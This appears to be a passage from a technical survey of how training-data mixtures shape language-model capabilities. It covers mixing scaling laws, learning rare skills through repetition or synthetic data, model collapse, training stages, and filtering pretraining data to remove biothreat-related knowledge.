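In both laws, the loss on one domain depends on the weights of the others, but neither formula explains why. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) derives this dependence from an extension of the quantization model, in which a language model learns separate skills in order of importance. The paper assumes that all domains need the same common skills, such as basic grammar, but each also has its own rare skills. The model has room for a limited number of skills, so learning more of one domain's rare skills leaves less room for those of other domains.

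Take two equally difficult domains and ignore the shared skills. If the model learns x₁ skills from one domain and x₂ from the other, the missing skills add cx₁^−b and cx₂^−b to their losses. The exponent b is the α of the original quantization model, so a lower b means that more of the loss comes from very rare skills. Training minimizes the weighted sum

h₁cx₁^−b + h₂cx₂^−b

with x₁ + x₂ equal to the model's capacity. At the best division, moving a little capacity from one domain to the other must gain exactly as much as it loses:

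h₁bcx₁^−(b+1) = h₂bcx₂^−(b+1)

Rearranging gives

x₁/x₂ = (h₁/h₂)^(1/(b+1))

For b = 0.5, the exponent 1/(b+1) is 2/3. With weights of 90% and 10%, the ratio of capacities is 9^(2/3), or about 4.33, so the domains receive 81% and 19% of the capacity. The last two columns of the table compare each domain's loss from missing skills with the same loss in a model that uses all its capacity for that domain.

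| Weights | Capacity shares | Relative loss, domain 1 | Relative loss, domain 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 75% and 25% | 68% and 32% | 1.22 | 1.76 |
| 90% and 10% | 81% and 19% | 1.11 | 2.31 |
| 99% and 1% | 96% and 4% | 1.02 | 4.73 |

The smaller domain gets a larger share of the model's capacity than its share of the training mix, because its most common skills are still worth learning. Reducing its weight from 10% to 1% doubles its loss from missing skills and improves the larger domain by only 8%.

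In this example the capacity shares do not depend on model size, but they would if the domains' tails differed. If the weights are equal but b is 0.5 for one domain and 1 for the other, the domain with the lower b takes 69% of the capacity in a model with room for about 145 skills, and 88% in one with room for about 11,400. The larger model has already learned the most useful skills in the other domain, so it gains more from the longer tail of the domain with the lower b.

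The capacity argument alone has an implausible consequence. Training minimizes the loss weighted by h, and the developer wants to minimize the loss weighted by w, so the best choice would always be to set h equal to w. In practice the best training weights often differ considerably from the target weights. Dai and Zheng explain the difference by adding a noise term, since a model also needs enough examples to learn a skill accurately:

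L_i ≈ c_i x_i^−b_i + A_i/(D × h_i)^a_i + E_i

Suppose two domains matter equally and a is 0.5 for both, but A is twice as large for the harder one. Minimizing the noise alone would give the harder domain 61% of the tokens. The capacity term favours 50% if the domains are otherwise alike, so the best weight lies in between. With more training data and the same model, the noise shrinks and the best weight moves back towards the target.

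Dai and Zheng tested their laws on 64 models with 1 billion parameters, each trained on a different mixture of 17 domains. They fitted each law to some of the models and used it to predict the results of the others. RegMix, discussed below, uses a general regression instead of the formula.

| Law | Average relative error | Average absolute error | Constants to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity and noise | 1.53% | 0.034 | 85 |
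| Capacity only | 2.06% | 0.051 | 51 |
| Additive law | 2.21% | 0.052 | 595 |
| RegMix | 6.48% | 0.136 | 289 |
| Exponential law | 6.99% | 0.059 | 323 |

The comparison favours laws with few constants, because the additive law has 35 constants per domain, which must be estimated from fewer than 64 models. The exponential law also looks much better by absolute error than by relative error. When fitting laws with a noise term, Dai and Zheng left out observations with zero weight, where that term would be infinite, so not every law was fitted to the same observations.

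More usefully, they also used the law to choose mixtures for larger models. Using only runs with 200 million parameters and 8 billion tokens, they calculated a four-domain mixture for a model with 700 million parameters and 16 billion tokens. It gave a lower loss than both the best mixture for the smaller scale and the additive law's choice. In another test, with seven domains, they extrapolated from 122 million parameters to 1 billion. Their mixture matched one that Shukor and colleagues had derived from much larger runs, including some at the target scale. The law therefore predicted useful changes to the mixture over a three- to eightfold increase in model size, but developers of the largest models would need it to work over a far greater range.

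The assumption that rare skills never overlap is too strong, since programmers and mathematicians both need logic. In simulations, the fitting errors stayed low when up to 40% of the rare skills were shared. But the simulations cannot measure how much real sources have in common.

### Abrupt changes in what a model learns

Mixing laws describe smooth changes in loss, but a small change in a source's weight can sometimes decide whether a model learns the knowledge in that source at all. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), by Gu, Lyu and colleagues, describes sudden jumps in what a model learns when either its size or the weight of the knowledge source crosses a threshold. It also relates the threshold frequency to model size by a power law.

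Capacity competition offers a simple explanation. Suppose that a developer adds a collection of M equally frequent facts, with a total weight of h, to ordinary web text. Assume that every fact or web skill takes up the same capacity and saves the same loss, so the model learns whichever are most frequent. Each fact accounts for h/M of the training data. If the model has room for N skills, the rarest web skill it can hold accounts for about (1 − h)bN^−(b+1). The model starts to learn the facts when they become more frequent than this skill, or approximately when

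h > M × b × N^−(b+1)

With 1,000 facts, room for 10,000 skills and b = 0.5, the threshold is a weight of 0.05%. As facts replace web skills, the web skills that remain are harder to displace because they are more common. Even so, a weight of 0.059% is enough for the model to learn all 1,000 facts. The jump is sharp because the facts are equally frequent. If their frequencies varied widely, the model would improve gradually as the weight increased.

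In a model with ten times the capacity, the threshold is about 32 times lower. A small trial model could therefore learn nothing from a source that would teach a larger model every fact in it, so a developer might wrongly discard the source. Training the small model for longer would not help, because it lacks capacity, not examples.

The same calculation suggests that the model could learn more facts if the developer removed some from the training data. At a weight of 0.04%, the model would learn none of the 1,000 facts. If the developer kept only 500 and gave them the same total weight, each would appear twice as often, and the model would learn all 500. Stating each fact in fewer tokens would also raise its frequency. Gu and colleagues tested strategies for low weights, including one they call Compact Knowledge Mixing.

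### Sources that help each other

Training on one kind of text sometimes improves performance on another, so sources do not only compete with each other. Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, estimated these effects from 52 open models with known training mixtures and between 70 million and 20 billion parameters. They divided the training data into eight domains and used 11 benchmarks.

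Their law allows the mixture to change how quickly the loss on a benchmark falls with more data. The data exponent becomes

β + h₁γ₁ + h₂γ₂ + …

where each γ describes the effect of one domain on that benchmark. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, γ was 0.47 for code and 1.34 for mathematics. Moving 10% of the tokens from a domain with a γ of zero to mathematics would therefore raise the exponent by 0.134. The ordinary scaling law explained 41% of the variation in HumanEval results between models, and the new one explained 92% of the variation in models left out of the fit.

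The surprisingly large value for mathematics should be interpreted cautiously because Hamidieh and colleagues did not assign the mixtures at random, and domains often vary together in published datasets. For example, some models in their sample came from an experiment that removed code and mathematics together. The researchers therefore describe their estimates as associations rather than causal effects.

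To test whether the estimates are useful, the researchers trained new models on the mixtures that their law predicted would be best and worst for three benchmarks. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions. The values are losses in bits per byte. The balanced mixture gives every domain equal weight.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Balanced | Predicted best | Predicted worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
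| HumanEval | 30 million | 1.268 | 1.110 | 1.503 |
| GSM8K | 30 million | 1.818 | 1.779 | 1.935 |
| IFEval | 30 million | 1.451 | 1.513 | 1.551 |
| HumanEval | 150 million | 0.868 | 0.721 | 1.058 |
| GSM8K | 150 million | 1.643 | 1.402 | 1.591 |
| IFEval | 150 million | 1.366 | 1.324 | 1.365 |

The predicted best mixture beat the predicted worst in all six comparisons. For HumanEval this is an easy test, because the best mixture was largely code and mathematics and the worst was largely books and encyclopedias. The balanced mixture is a harder baseline to beat. It did better than the predicted best mixture for IFEval at the smaller size, but for GSM8K at the larger size the balanced mixture did worse than even the predicted worst.

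Hamidieh and colleagues also estimated whether pairs of domains help more together than separately. Code combined with science or mathematics had the largest positive effects, while mathematics combined with books had a negative one. Including these pairs in the analysis raised the typical share of variation explained only from 90.6% to 91.2%, and the new training runs did not test them. The evidence that code and mathematics each help with programming is therefore stronger than the evidence that they help more in combination.

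Mixture weights also don't specify whether the sources appear together in the same example. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, trained small networks to add a digit shown in an image to one spoken in a recording and give the last digit of the sum. Either input alone was useless for this task. The networks did no better than chance until they had about 2,900 distinct pairs and had seen pairs about 40,000 times, counting repeats. Extra unpaired images and recordings did not help them with the sum. The experiment did not test text, but something similar might hold there, in which case a document that works through a proof in code would teach a skill that separate collections of proofs and programs do not.

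### When small trial runs mislead

Most methods for choosing weights depend on small models. *RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trains many small models on different mixtures, fits a regression to the results, and trains the large model on the mixture with the best predicted score. This works if mixtures that are better for small models are also better for large ones. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) calls this assumption rank invariance and notes that the additive law also depends on it.

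Some methods save more computation by relying on the stronger assumption that a model trained on the mixture can be approximated by training one model on each domain and combining their predictions. This avoids training a new model for every set of weights, but it cannot capture skills that a model would learn only from training on several domains together.

*Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (Yuan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which rank invariance fails. The domains' order of importance in small runs reversed with ten times as much data. Power laws fitted to the small runs also poorly predicted later losses on text from Stack Exchange and Hacker News. Yuan and colleagues use these cases to motivate their method, which adjusts the weights during training, so the cases show that reversals occur but not how common they are.

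Even when the best mixture changes with scale, ignoring the change may do little harm. For models trained on both images and text, the joint law of Shukor and colleagues predicted that larger models should get more text, and that longer training should use a smaller share of documents that mix images into the text. But mixtures from the additive law, which ignores scale, performed about as well as those from the joint law. This would make sense if the loss changes as little near the best mixture as it did in the earlier example.

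Predicting the best mixture leaves more room for error when model size changes more. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) presents a mixture law that accounts for model size and tests it on models with up to 55 billion parameters, of which about 1.2 billion are active for each token. The law selected mixtures that led to higher benchmark accuracy than the comparison methods did, with less computation.

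How far a developer can trust a small run also depends on the benchmark. For *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson, Tai and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora. They checked how well the small models' results predicted which corpora would be best at the largest size. Good predictions took much less computation for MMLU and ARC than for HellaSwag, and SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, was hard to predict at every size. A developer may therefore need larger trial models for some abilities than for others. The study compared whole corpora, not different weights for the same sources, so it doesn't directly show how well small models can reveal the effect of changing one source's weight by a few percentage points.

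### Equal weights as a baseline

The simplest method gives every source the same weight and requires no trial runs. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared it with existing methods for choosing weights, using six datasets and models with 160 million parameters. Each existing method did worse than equal weights on at least one dataset, by up to 6.9 points of perplexity.

Chen and colleagues showed that the existing methods all minimize a predicted average loss but assume different mixing laws. They traced the poor results to inaccurate estimates of the constants in those laws. Their method, Aioli, keeps re-estimating the constants during training and adjusts the weights accordingly. It beat equal weights on all six datasets, though its developers ran the tests themselves.

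Later laws have done better than equal weights in their developers' tests. Compared with equal weights, the optimized 7-billion-parameter models of Shukor and colleagues had higher CORE scores, and Dai and Zheng report lower average domain loss in all their comparisons on that measure. But none of these tests is an independent comparison on the datasets where the earlier methods failed.

Equal weights are a particularly strong choice when the target is the average loss over all sources. Under the capacity argument, they are then optimal, and other weights can do better only if the sources differ in difficulty or interact. A more specific target leaves more room for improvement. In the tests by Hamidieh and colleagues, the predicted best mixture reduced the larger model's loss on HumanEval by 17% compared with equal weights, but its loss on IFEval by only 3%.

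Equal weights also depend on how the developer divides the data. If web text is one of seven sources, it gets 14% of the tokens. If the developer splits web text into ten topics and leaves the other six sources whole, web text gets 63%. A developer should therefore settle on the domains before running the comparison, and include equal weights at every trial size. Unless a fitted mixture beats equal weights by more than the difference between two seeds, the trial gives no reason to prefer it.

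## Adding skills that are rare in the data

A model with a low average loss can still fail on an obscure disease, a minor language or an unusual task, because such material makes up very little of its training data. To add the missing skill, a developer can repeat the relevant text, create more of it, or use it at a different stage of training. Each option takes computation or labour, so the developer should first check whether scarcity is the cause of the failure.

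### Comparing frequency with accuracy

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) compared models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of relevant documents in their training data. For a question about which city Dante was born in, the relevant documents were those that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions that had about 10 relevant documents and over 55% of those that had about 10,000. Accuracy rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase, so doubling the number of documents would add only about three.

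Kandpal and colleagues used two tests to check whether models do worse on rare facts simply because those facts are harder. People who could read the relevant background text were most accurate on questions about the rarest facts, whereas the models were least accurate on these. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the web collection C4, then trained another after deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy on those questions fell sharply where many documents had supported the answer, but only slightly where few had, because the original model had already got most of those wrong. The deletions removed 30% of C4 and shortened the training run, which may account for part of the drop. The experiment is still much stronger evidence of a causal link than the correlation alone.

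Newer models show the same pattern. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) studied nanochat, a family of small models with fully public training data. They searched 97 million web documents for the answers to two sets of questions, and used another language model to reject passages that contained the right words by coincidence. Models with 1.9 and 2.2 billion parameters were more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers appeared in over 50 documents as on those whose answers appeared in one to five.

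Models with 561 million parameters showed no such increase. Gu and colleagues suggest that these models were too small to memorize the facts. But they also answered only about 2% of the questions when the prompt included a passage from the training data containing the answer, so they may have been bad at answering questions in general. Either way, adding documents about rare facts would probably have helped them little.

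Making a model much larger does not solve the problem. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 70B writes markedly less accurate biographies of rarely mentioned people than of famous ones. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated the trend for BLOOM and estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters, roughly 5,700 times as many as BLOOM, to do well on questions with few relevant documents in the training data. That extrapolation extends too far to be a reliable forecast, but it suggests that increasing size alone is an inefficient way to learn rare facts.

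Giving the model the relevant text when it needs it often takes fewer resources than training on that text. In the nanochat tests, the largest models correctly answered about 50% of questions from Google searches when given a 200-word passage containing the answer, up from about 25% without it. Frequency in the training data still mattered, but less. This approach suits facts that a document can state. It probably helps less with something like a rare language, which a model cannot learn from one passage.

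More documents would not fix all of a model's failures on rare subjects. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, survey knowledge that is rare because of its language, culture, specialist subject or date, and describe several ways in which models lose it. Tokenizers split unfamiliar words into many fragments. Post-training can teach a model to avoid obscure questions. Common methods of generating text discard improbable tokens, which may include a correct but rare answer. A developer can look for the last two causes by testing the model before post-training and checking what probability it gives the right answer.

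### Repeating scarce text

If scarcity is the cause and no more text exists, the simplest remedy is to train on the same text several times. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the best-known guideline, which comes from Muennighoff and colleagues (2023). When a developer trains on a single dataset, up to about four passes are nearly as useful as the same amount of new text. Gains remain meaningful up to about 16 passes and end at about 40.

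Scarce text usually makes up only part of the training data, however. A developer who wants a model to learn German from a small collection can mix it with plentiful English text and repeat only the German. Sedova and colleagues studied such mixtures in over 2,000 training runs, using models with 101 million to 805 million parameters. The number of passes over the scarce text is

r = h × D_total / D_target

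where h is its mixture weight, D_total the length of the run in tokens and D_target the number of distinct tokens of scarce text. With 50 million German tokens and a weight of 2%, a run of 50 billion tokens makes 20 passes.

Their scaling law treats r passes as equivalent to a smaller amount of new text:

D_T = D_target × (1 + r₁ × (1 − e^(−(r−1)/r₁)))

The constant r₁ sets how slowly repeated text loses its value. The table uses an invented r₁ of 15.

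| Passes | Equivalent passes of new text | Value of one more pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.79 |
| 17 | 10.8 | 0.33 |
| 35 | 14.4 | 0.10 |

The law then adds the generic text and predicts the loss on the scarce domain:

D_eff = (1 − h) × D_total + τ × D_T

L = E + A/D_eff^α + γh

Here τ is the value of a new token of scarce text relative to a generic one, and γh is a penalty for giving the scarce text a large share. If τ is 20, a scarce token on its 36th pass is still worth about two generic tokens, so heavy repetition can make sense even after the text has lost most of its value. The generic text also keeps supplying new material, which delays overfitting, in which the model memorizes the repeated text and gets worse at predicting new text of the same kind.

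In the German experiments, the best number of passes over the German data reached 15 to 20. The best share of German in the training mix varied much more. With 50 million German tokens, it was 9.5% for the smallest model and 1.9% for a model with 539 million parameters and a much longer run. Both shares amount to about 20 passes.

Sedova and colleagues also trained models on generic web text with two scarce sources, Wikipedia and a collection of scientific papers called peS2o. The law they had fitted to two-source mixtures gave recommended counts of 35 passes over the Wikipedia set and 17 over the scientific papers. The scientific set was five times as large as the Wikipedia set in every configuration they tested, so its 17 passes used about 2.4 times as many training tokens as the 35 passes over Wikipedia.

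The best number of passes is lower for larger sets because each pass displaces more generic text. When the two sources together had 120 million tokens, about 30 passes worked best, taking up 12% of the 30-billion-token run. Thirty passes over the largest version, which had 3 billion tokens, would have needed three times the whole run, and the best number was below seven. Making 35 passes over one source and 17 over the other, as recommended for each separately, gave a lower average loss than the best mixture with equal passes over both.

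The law is only a rough guide. Following its recommended weight would typically have wasted 26% of the training tokens compared with the best weight, and more than three quarters in a tenth of cases. Following a law that didn't account for repetition would typically have wasted 88%. As in other long training runs, a looser filter can work better than repeating a very small set. With 30 billion training tokens, the top 1% of web pages by quality score gave a loss of 2.80, while pages between the 90th and 99th percentiles gave 2.33.

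These results are all about loss on text of the same kind, which does not measure how many rare facts a model can recall. A repeated document has the same wording each time, but the documents that Kandpal and colleagues counted could state a fact in many ways. Training on one article 35 times may therefore teach its facts less reliably than training on 35 different articles that state them.

### Creating new text

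Developers can have a language model rewrite existing documents to vary the wording, although the Olmo team gained little from this over good natural text. The facts still come from the source, so rewriting mainly adds new ways to express them.

Generating documents from scratch can add more, but gaps in what the generator has learned limit what it can supply. The essay *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* names two conditions that make generated text useful. One is grounding, which means giving the generator a reliable source. In a quick test for the essay, Claude wrote stories about a historic event and set three out of four at the Lighthouse of Alexandria. Adding an encyclopedia article about a less famous event to the prompt would give more variety and fewer invented facts. The other condition is verification. For example, a developer can test generated repairs to a program and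 keep only those that pass.

Rodchenko, Noy and colleagues (2025), in *Not Every AI Problem is a Data Problem*, also attribute some of the progress in mathematics and coding to synthetic data, which helps in those fields because software can check the results. They doubt that generated text can replace data from people and sensors in most other fields.

A few hundred examples may be enough to teach a rare skill when a program can generate and check them. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. The models performed each operation almost perfectly but solved none of 150 problems that combined the two, with 64 attempts at each. After training on 300 generated examples of combined operations, the three models succeeded in 19%, 75% and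 96% of their attempts. These tasks are far simpler than most skills a developer would want to add, and the examples were easy to specify.

### Model collapse and the loss of rare cases

Generated text can also make rare skills rarer. If a model seldom writes about some subject and developers train the next model on its output, the next model's training data may contain even less about that subject. Researchers call the resulting decline over generations model collapse, but they disagree on its definition. The definitions listed in *Context Collapse* (2026) range from a rapid and severe loss of performance to any increase in error. The most relevant here is coverage collapse, in which rare cases disappear and the model can handle only common ones.

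Random sampling alone can eliminate rare skills when each model trains on the previous model's output. Suppose each model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training set, then generates a set of the same size for the next model. A skill with one example has a 37% chance of being absent from the next set, after which it cannot return, and an 84% chance of disappearing within ten generations. A skill with 12 examples, like the one ranked 100,000th in a billion samples, has a 13% chance of disappearing within ten generations and a 33% chance within twenty. Actual models could lose rare skills faster, because common generation methods discard improbable tokens.

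This calculation assumes that developers discard the original data. *Position* (2025) distinguishes between replacing real data with generated data and accumulating both. Replacement removes all the real data after one generation, while accumulation keeps the original examples, though their share shrinks towards zero. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, accumulation can avoid collapse even as the share of real data vanishes, provided the datasets are large enough. It also gives artificial examples where those assumptions don't hold and collapse happens arbitrarily quickly.

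New real data also help protect against collapse. For the simple problem of estimating how often each of several categories occurs, *Model non-collapse* (2025) concludes that collapse does not occur, under any accepted definition, if there is always some chance of drawing real samples. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) derives a minimum weight for newly collected real data that also prevents collapse.

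*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) is more pessimistic. It describes collapse as inevitable when developers train only on synthetic data, and as possible even when synthetic data make up a small share. The first claim agrees with the calculation above. The second depends heavily on how collapse is defined, since the strictest definition counts even a tiny increase in error. The second claim is also no reason to reject generated text that has been shown to improve the intended skill.

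A developer should keep the original documents and count the examples of rare skills in any generated text before adding it. Keeping the originals preserves the number of rare examples but not their frequency. If generated text on common subjects makes a dataset ten times larger, a skill missing from the new text becomes ten times rarer, and a model with limited capacity may no longer learn it.

### When in training to add a skill

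The same examples may have more effect at one stage of training than at another. In *SPT*, Sun, Li and Cheng (2026) tested midtraining data for agentic tasks, in which a model uses software tools over several steps. Recordings of such work are expensive because developers must set up the tools, run a model and check the results. Sun and colleagues instead collected 38,040 public skill packages, sets of files that tell an AI system how to do a task, such as planning a comparison of two versions of a web page. A package typically contains instructions and may include scripts, templates and reference documents.

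Three models continued training on 348 million tokens each, one on skill packages, one on general text and one on recordings of agents at work. All three were then fine-tuned on the same examples of tool calls. The table gives average scores on four agentic benchmarks.

| Midtraining data | 1.6 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 21.4 | 28.5 |
| General text | 18.2 | 25.8 | 33.3 |
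| Recordings of agents | 20.6 | 28.5 | 44.1 |
| Skill packages | 25.4 | 38.4 | 53.5 |

General text helped too, so part of the gain came from the additional training, but the packages added another 7 to 20 points. Average scores on general benchmarks changed by less than one point compared with no midtraining.

Mixing packages with general text worked better still. In a separate comparison with the smallest model, a mixture of 30% packages and 70% general text gave a score of 38.6, compared with 22.1 for packages alone and 15.6 for general text alone. The total number of tokens was fixed, so the best mixture used only 30% as much package text as training on packages alone. The order of the files also mattered. Placing each supporting file directly after the instruction that mentions it gave 22.1, while random order gave 16.1.

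These results show that the choice of midtraining data matters, but not that midtraining is the best stage for skill packages, because Sun and colleagues did not try the packages in pretraining or fine-tuning. They also did not test long interactive tasks or models with more than 7 billion parameters.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, compared training stages more directly, using 100-million-parameter models and synthetic arithmetic problems. The same calculation could appear in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Their post-training used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely.

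The researchers varied how much of the pretraining data came from one setting, and included only its simplest problems, which take two operations. They then gave every model the same reinforcement learning, with half of the problems from that setting. When the setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models failed to transfer their abilities to it. With 1%, they could solve some of its problems with as many as 20 operations, counting a problem as solved if at least one of 128 attempts succeeded. Whether reinforcement learning worked therefore depended on a small amount of basic material in pretraining. But 1% of a 10-billion-token run is 100 million tokens, far more than most rare skills receive.

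Zhang and colleagues also divided a fixed amount of computation between midtraining and reinforcement learning. Pretraining had covered problems with 2 to 10 operations, and both later stages used problems with 11 to 14. On new problems with 11 to 14 operations, spending 80% of the computation on midtraining gave the best accuracy on a single attempt. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, which no stage had included, spending 80% on reinforcement learning worked better.

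Reinforcement learning can fail even when a model can perform every part of a solution. Qu applied the same reinforcement learning to models with different training histories, using problems that combined the two string operations. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts on new problems before and after this training.

| Earlier training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
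| Moving the digit only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Moving the digit, 100 combined examples | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Moving the digit, 300 combined examples | 0.3 → 17 | 0.1 → 23 | 0.5 → 40 |
| Both operations separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 48 | 0 → 0 |
| Both operations, 100 combined examples | 6 → 45 | 55 → 98 | 5 → 31 |
| Both operations, 300 combined examples | 75 → 99 | 96 → 99 | 19 → 87 |

If every attempt fails, every attempt receives the same reward, and the model has nothing to learn from. Gemma improved even though it had never succeeded on the test problems, apparently because it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. A developer should therefore measure success on the problems the model will practise on, as well as on a test set.

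The models in the third row were trained on addition only inside combined examples. They learned to use it there but almost always failed when Qu tested them on addition alone, so a test of the isolated operation would have wrongly suggested that they lacked the skill.

Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable is still contested, according to *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026). Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that both can happen. On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on a single attempt but not the share of problems solved within 128 attempts. On longer problems, it could raise both if the practice problems were only slightly beyond what the model could already do. These results come from small models and artificial tasks, and they concern capabilities. Data about how an AI system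 should behave may work best at a different stage of training.

### Are capability gaps data gaps?

*The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* makes the strongest case for looking to data first. According to the essay, models perform well on tasks with plentiful, high-quality training data and are fragile on novel ones, with "no notable signs of generalization". Its main example is programming. Public repositories gain over a billion recorded changes a year, which show both the finished programs and how programmers revise and discuss code. Scientific papers, by contrast, leave out most of the failed experiments and intermediate decisions, and checking a new claim may require a physical experiment. The essay therefore predicts that science will remain a weakness until suitable data exist.

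This account fits the history of language models, but developers also increased model size and computation and changed their training methods over the same period. The essay reports no experiment that separates these causes.

Rodchenko and colleagues argue that more data helps most when its patterns are stable. Translation is a good example because languages change slowly and developers know what kind of text a new language requires. In journalistic fact-checking, by contrast, new forms of misinformation keep appearing, and it is unclear which past examples would prepare a model for the next one. Rodchenko and colleagues also list reliable reasoning among the problems that need better architectures or learning methods, a judgment based largely on conversations with experts. They suggest that the mathematical structure of a dataset could predict which tasks will benefit from more data, but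 they do not test this.

OpenAI's o1 failed on complex problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics, but that result is now out of date as evidence about how well language models can reason. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier of a corrected version of the benchmark. The failures of o1 were therefore not a permanent limit of language models, although the score alone cannot establish whether new data, reinforcement learning or something else made the difference.

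The arithmetic experiments contradict the strongest form of the essay's claim about generalization. After reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, the models of Zhang and colleagues solved more problems with 15 to 20 operations, although no training stage had included any that long. But these models could transfer their abilities to a setting only after some exposure to it, and Qu's models made no progress without examples of the second operation. The data had to provide the parts of a solution, and reinforcement learning could then extend the ways the models combined them.

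Skill packages are evidence of another kind of transfer. They describe procedures without recording anyone carrying them out, yet they improved later tool use more than recordings did. Developers may therefore be able to fill a gap with data that look quite different from the task.

Two results also give some support to the view that more data can be of little use. Zhang and colleagues found that further training on problems within the pretraining range did not expand the set of such problems their models could solve in 128 attempts. And when Sun and colleagues raised the share of skill packages above 50%, agentic scores fell rapidly. These failures are better evidence for choosing data carefully than for a limit on what data can achieve. Neither experiment tested tasks like fact-checking, where the patterns keep changing, so that part of Rodchenko and colleagues' argument remains open.

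The data-gap explanation is hard to refute if every failure counts as proof that some data were missing. A developer can test it by stating in advance which material is missing, adding that material to one training run, and adding the same amount of other text to a second. The test tasks should require the same skill in a different format or setting, because the essay warns that generated data can fit a benchmark's format without making a model more useful. If the model improves only on tasks that look like the new examples, it has learned the format more than the skill. If it does not improve at all, it may have lacked the component skills, enough capacity or successful attempts to learn from, and the developer should check for these problems before collecting more of the same data.

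## Removing data to prevent unwanted capabilities

Developers sometimes try to keep a skill rare by leaving text that teaches it out of the training data. For example, a model that can explain how to make a dangerous pathogen more infectious could help someone build a weapon. Removing the text can work well for specialized scientific knowledge, but it works less well for general behaviour such as rudeness, and it cannot stop a model from using information in the prompt.

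### Why models learn things nobody asked for

Pretraining trains a model to predict all the text in its corpus, whatever the subject. If the corpus includes virology papers, knowing virology helps the model predict them, so it learns some virology even if the developer only wanted a writing assistant. A small amount of text can be enough. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, picked up basic French from short phrases scattered through English documents.

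Developers usually deal with dangerous knowledge in post-training, by teaching the model to refuse certain requests. The knowledge stays in the model's parameters, and some prompts can get around the refusal, as can fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset). Fine-tuning is a particular problem for open-weight models, because anyone can download and modify them and the developer cannot recall the copies. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, have consistently undone earlier safeguards. If a model never learned the dangerous material, an attacker has to teach the model that material, which should take far more data and training.

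### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same corpus. They wanted to remove the knowledge tested by WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is relatively harmless but closely related to biological weapons.

The filter had two stages. For the first, a language model extracted 6,178 technical terms from 15,231 papers on the target subjects. A program then flagged every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents and about 9.4% of the midtraining documents. In the second stage, a classifier labeled the flagged documents, and those labeled harmless went back into the corpus.

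The strong filter skipped the second stage and removed everything the program had flagged. The weak filter did the same in pretraining but used the classifier in midtraining, where it removed 5.0% of documents. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text more than once to reach that total.

Always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46% on WMDP-Bio, so the researchers dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question. They also made a second version in which the model doesn't see the options, and they compared the probabilities it gives to each answer. The table shows scores as percentages. Random guessing would score 25% on both biology tests. In LAMBADA, the model has to predict the last word of a passage.

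| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, options shown | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP-Bio, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

Both filters brought the score close to chance when the options were hidden. When the options were shown, the weak filter removed only half of the model's advantage over chance, perhaps because general biology and the wording of the answers still helped. General scores hardly changed, apart from a seven-point gain on LAMBADA that is unlikely to come from removing biology. There was only one model per filter, so differences of a point or two mean little.

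The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of papers about the target subjects, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen subjects. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but the same text did not raise the filtered models' biology scores.

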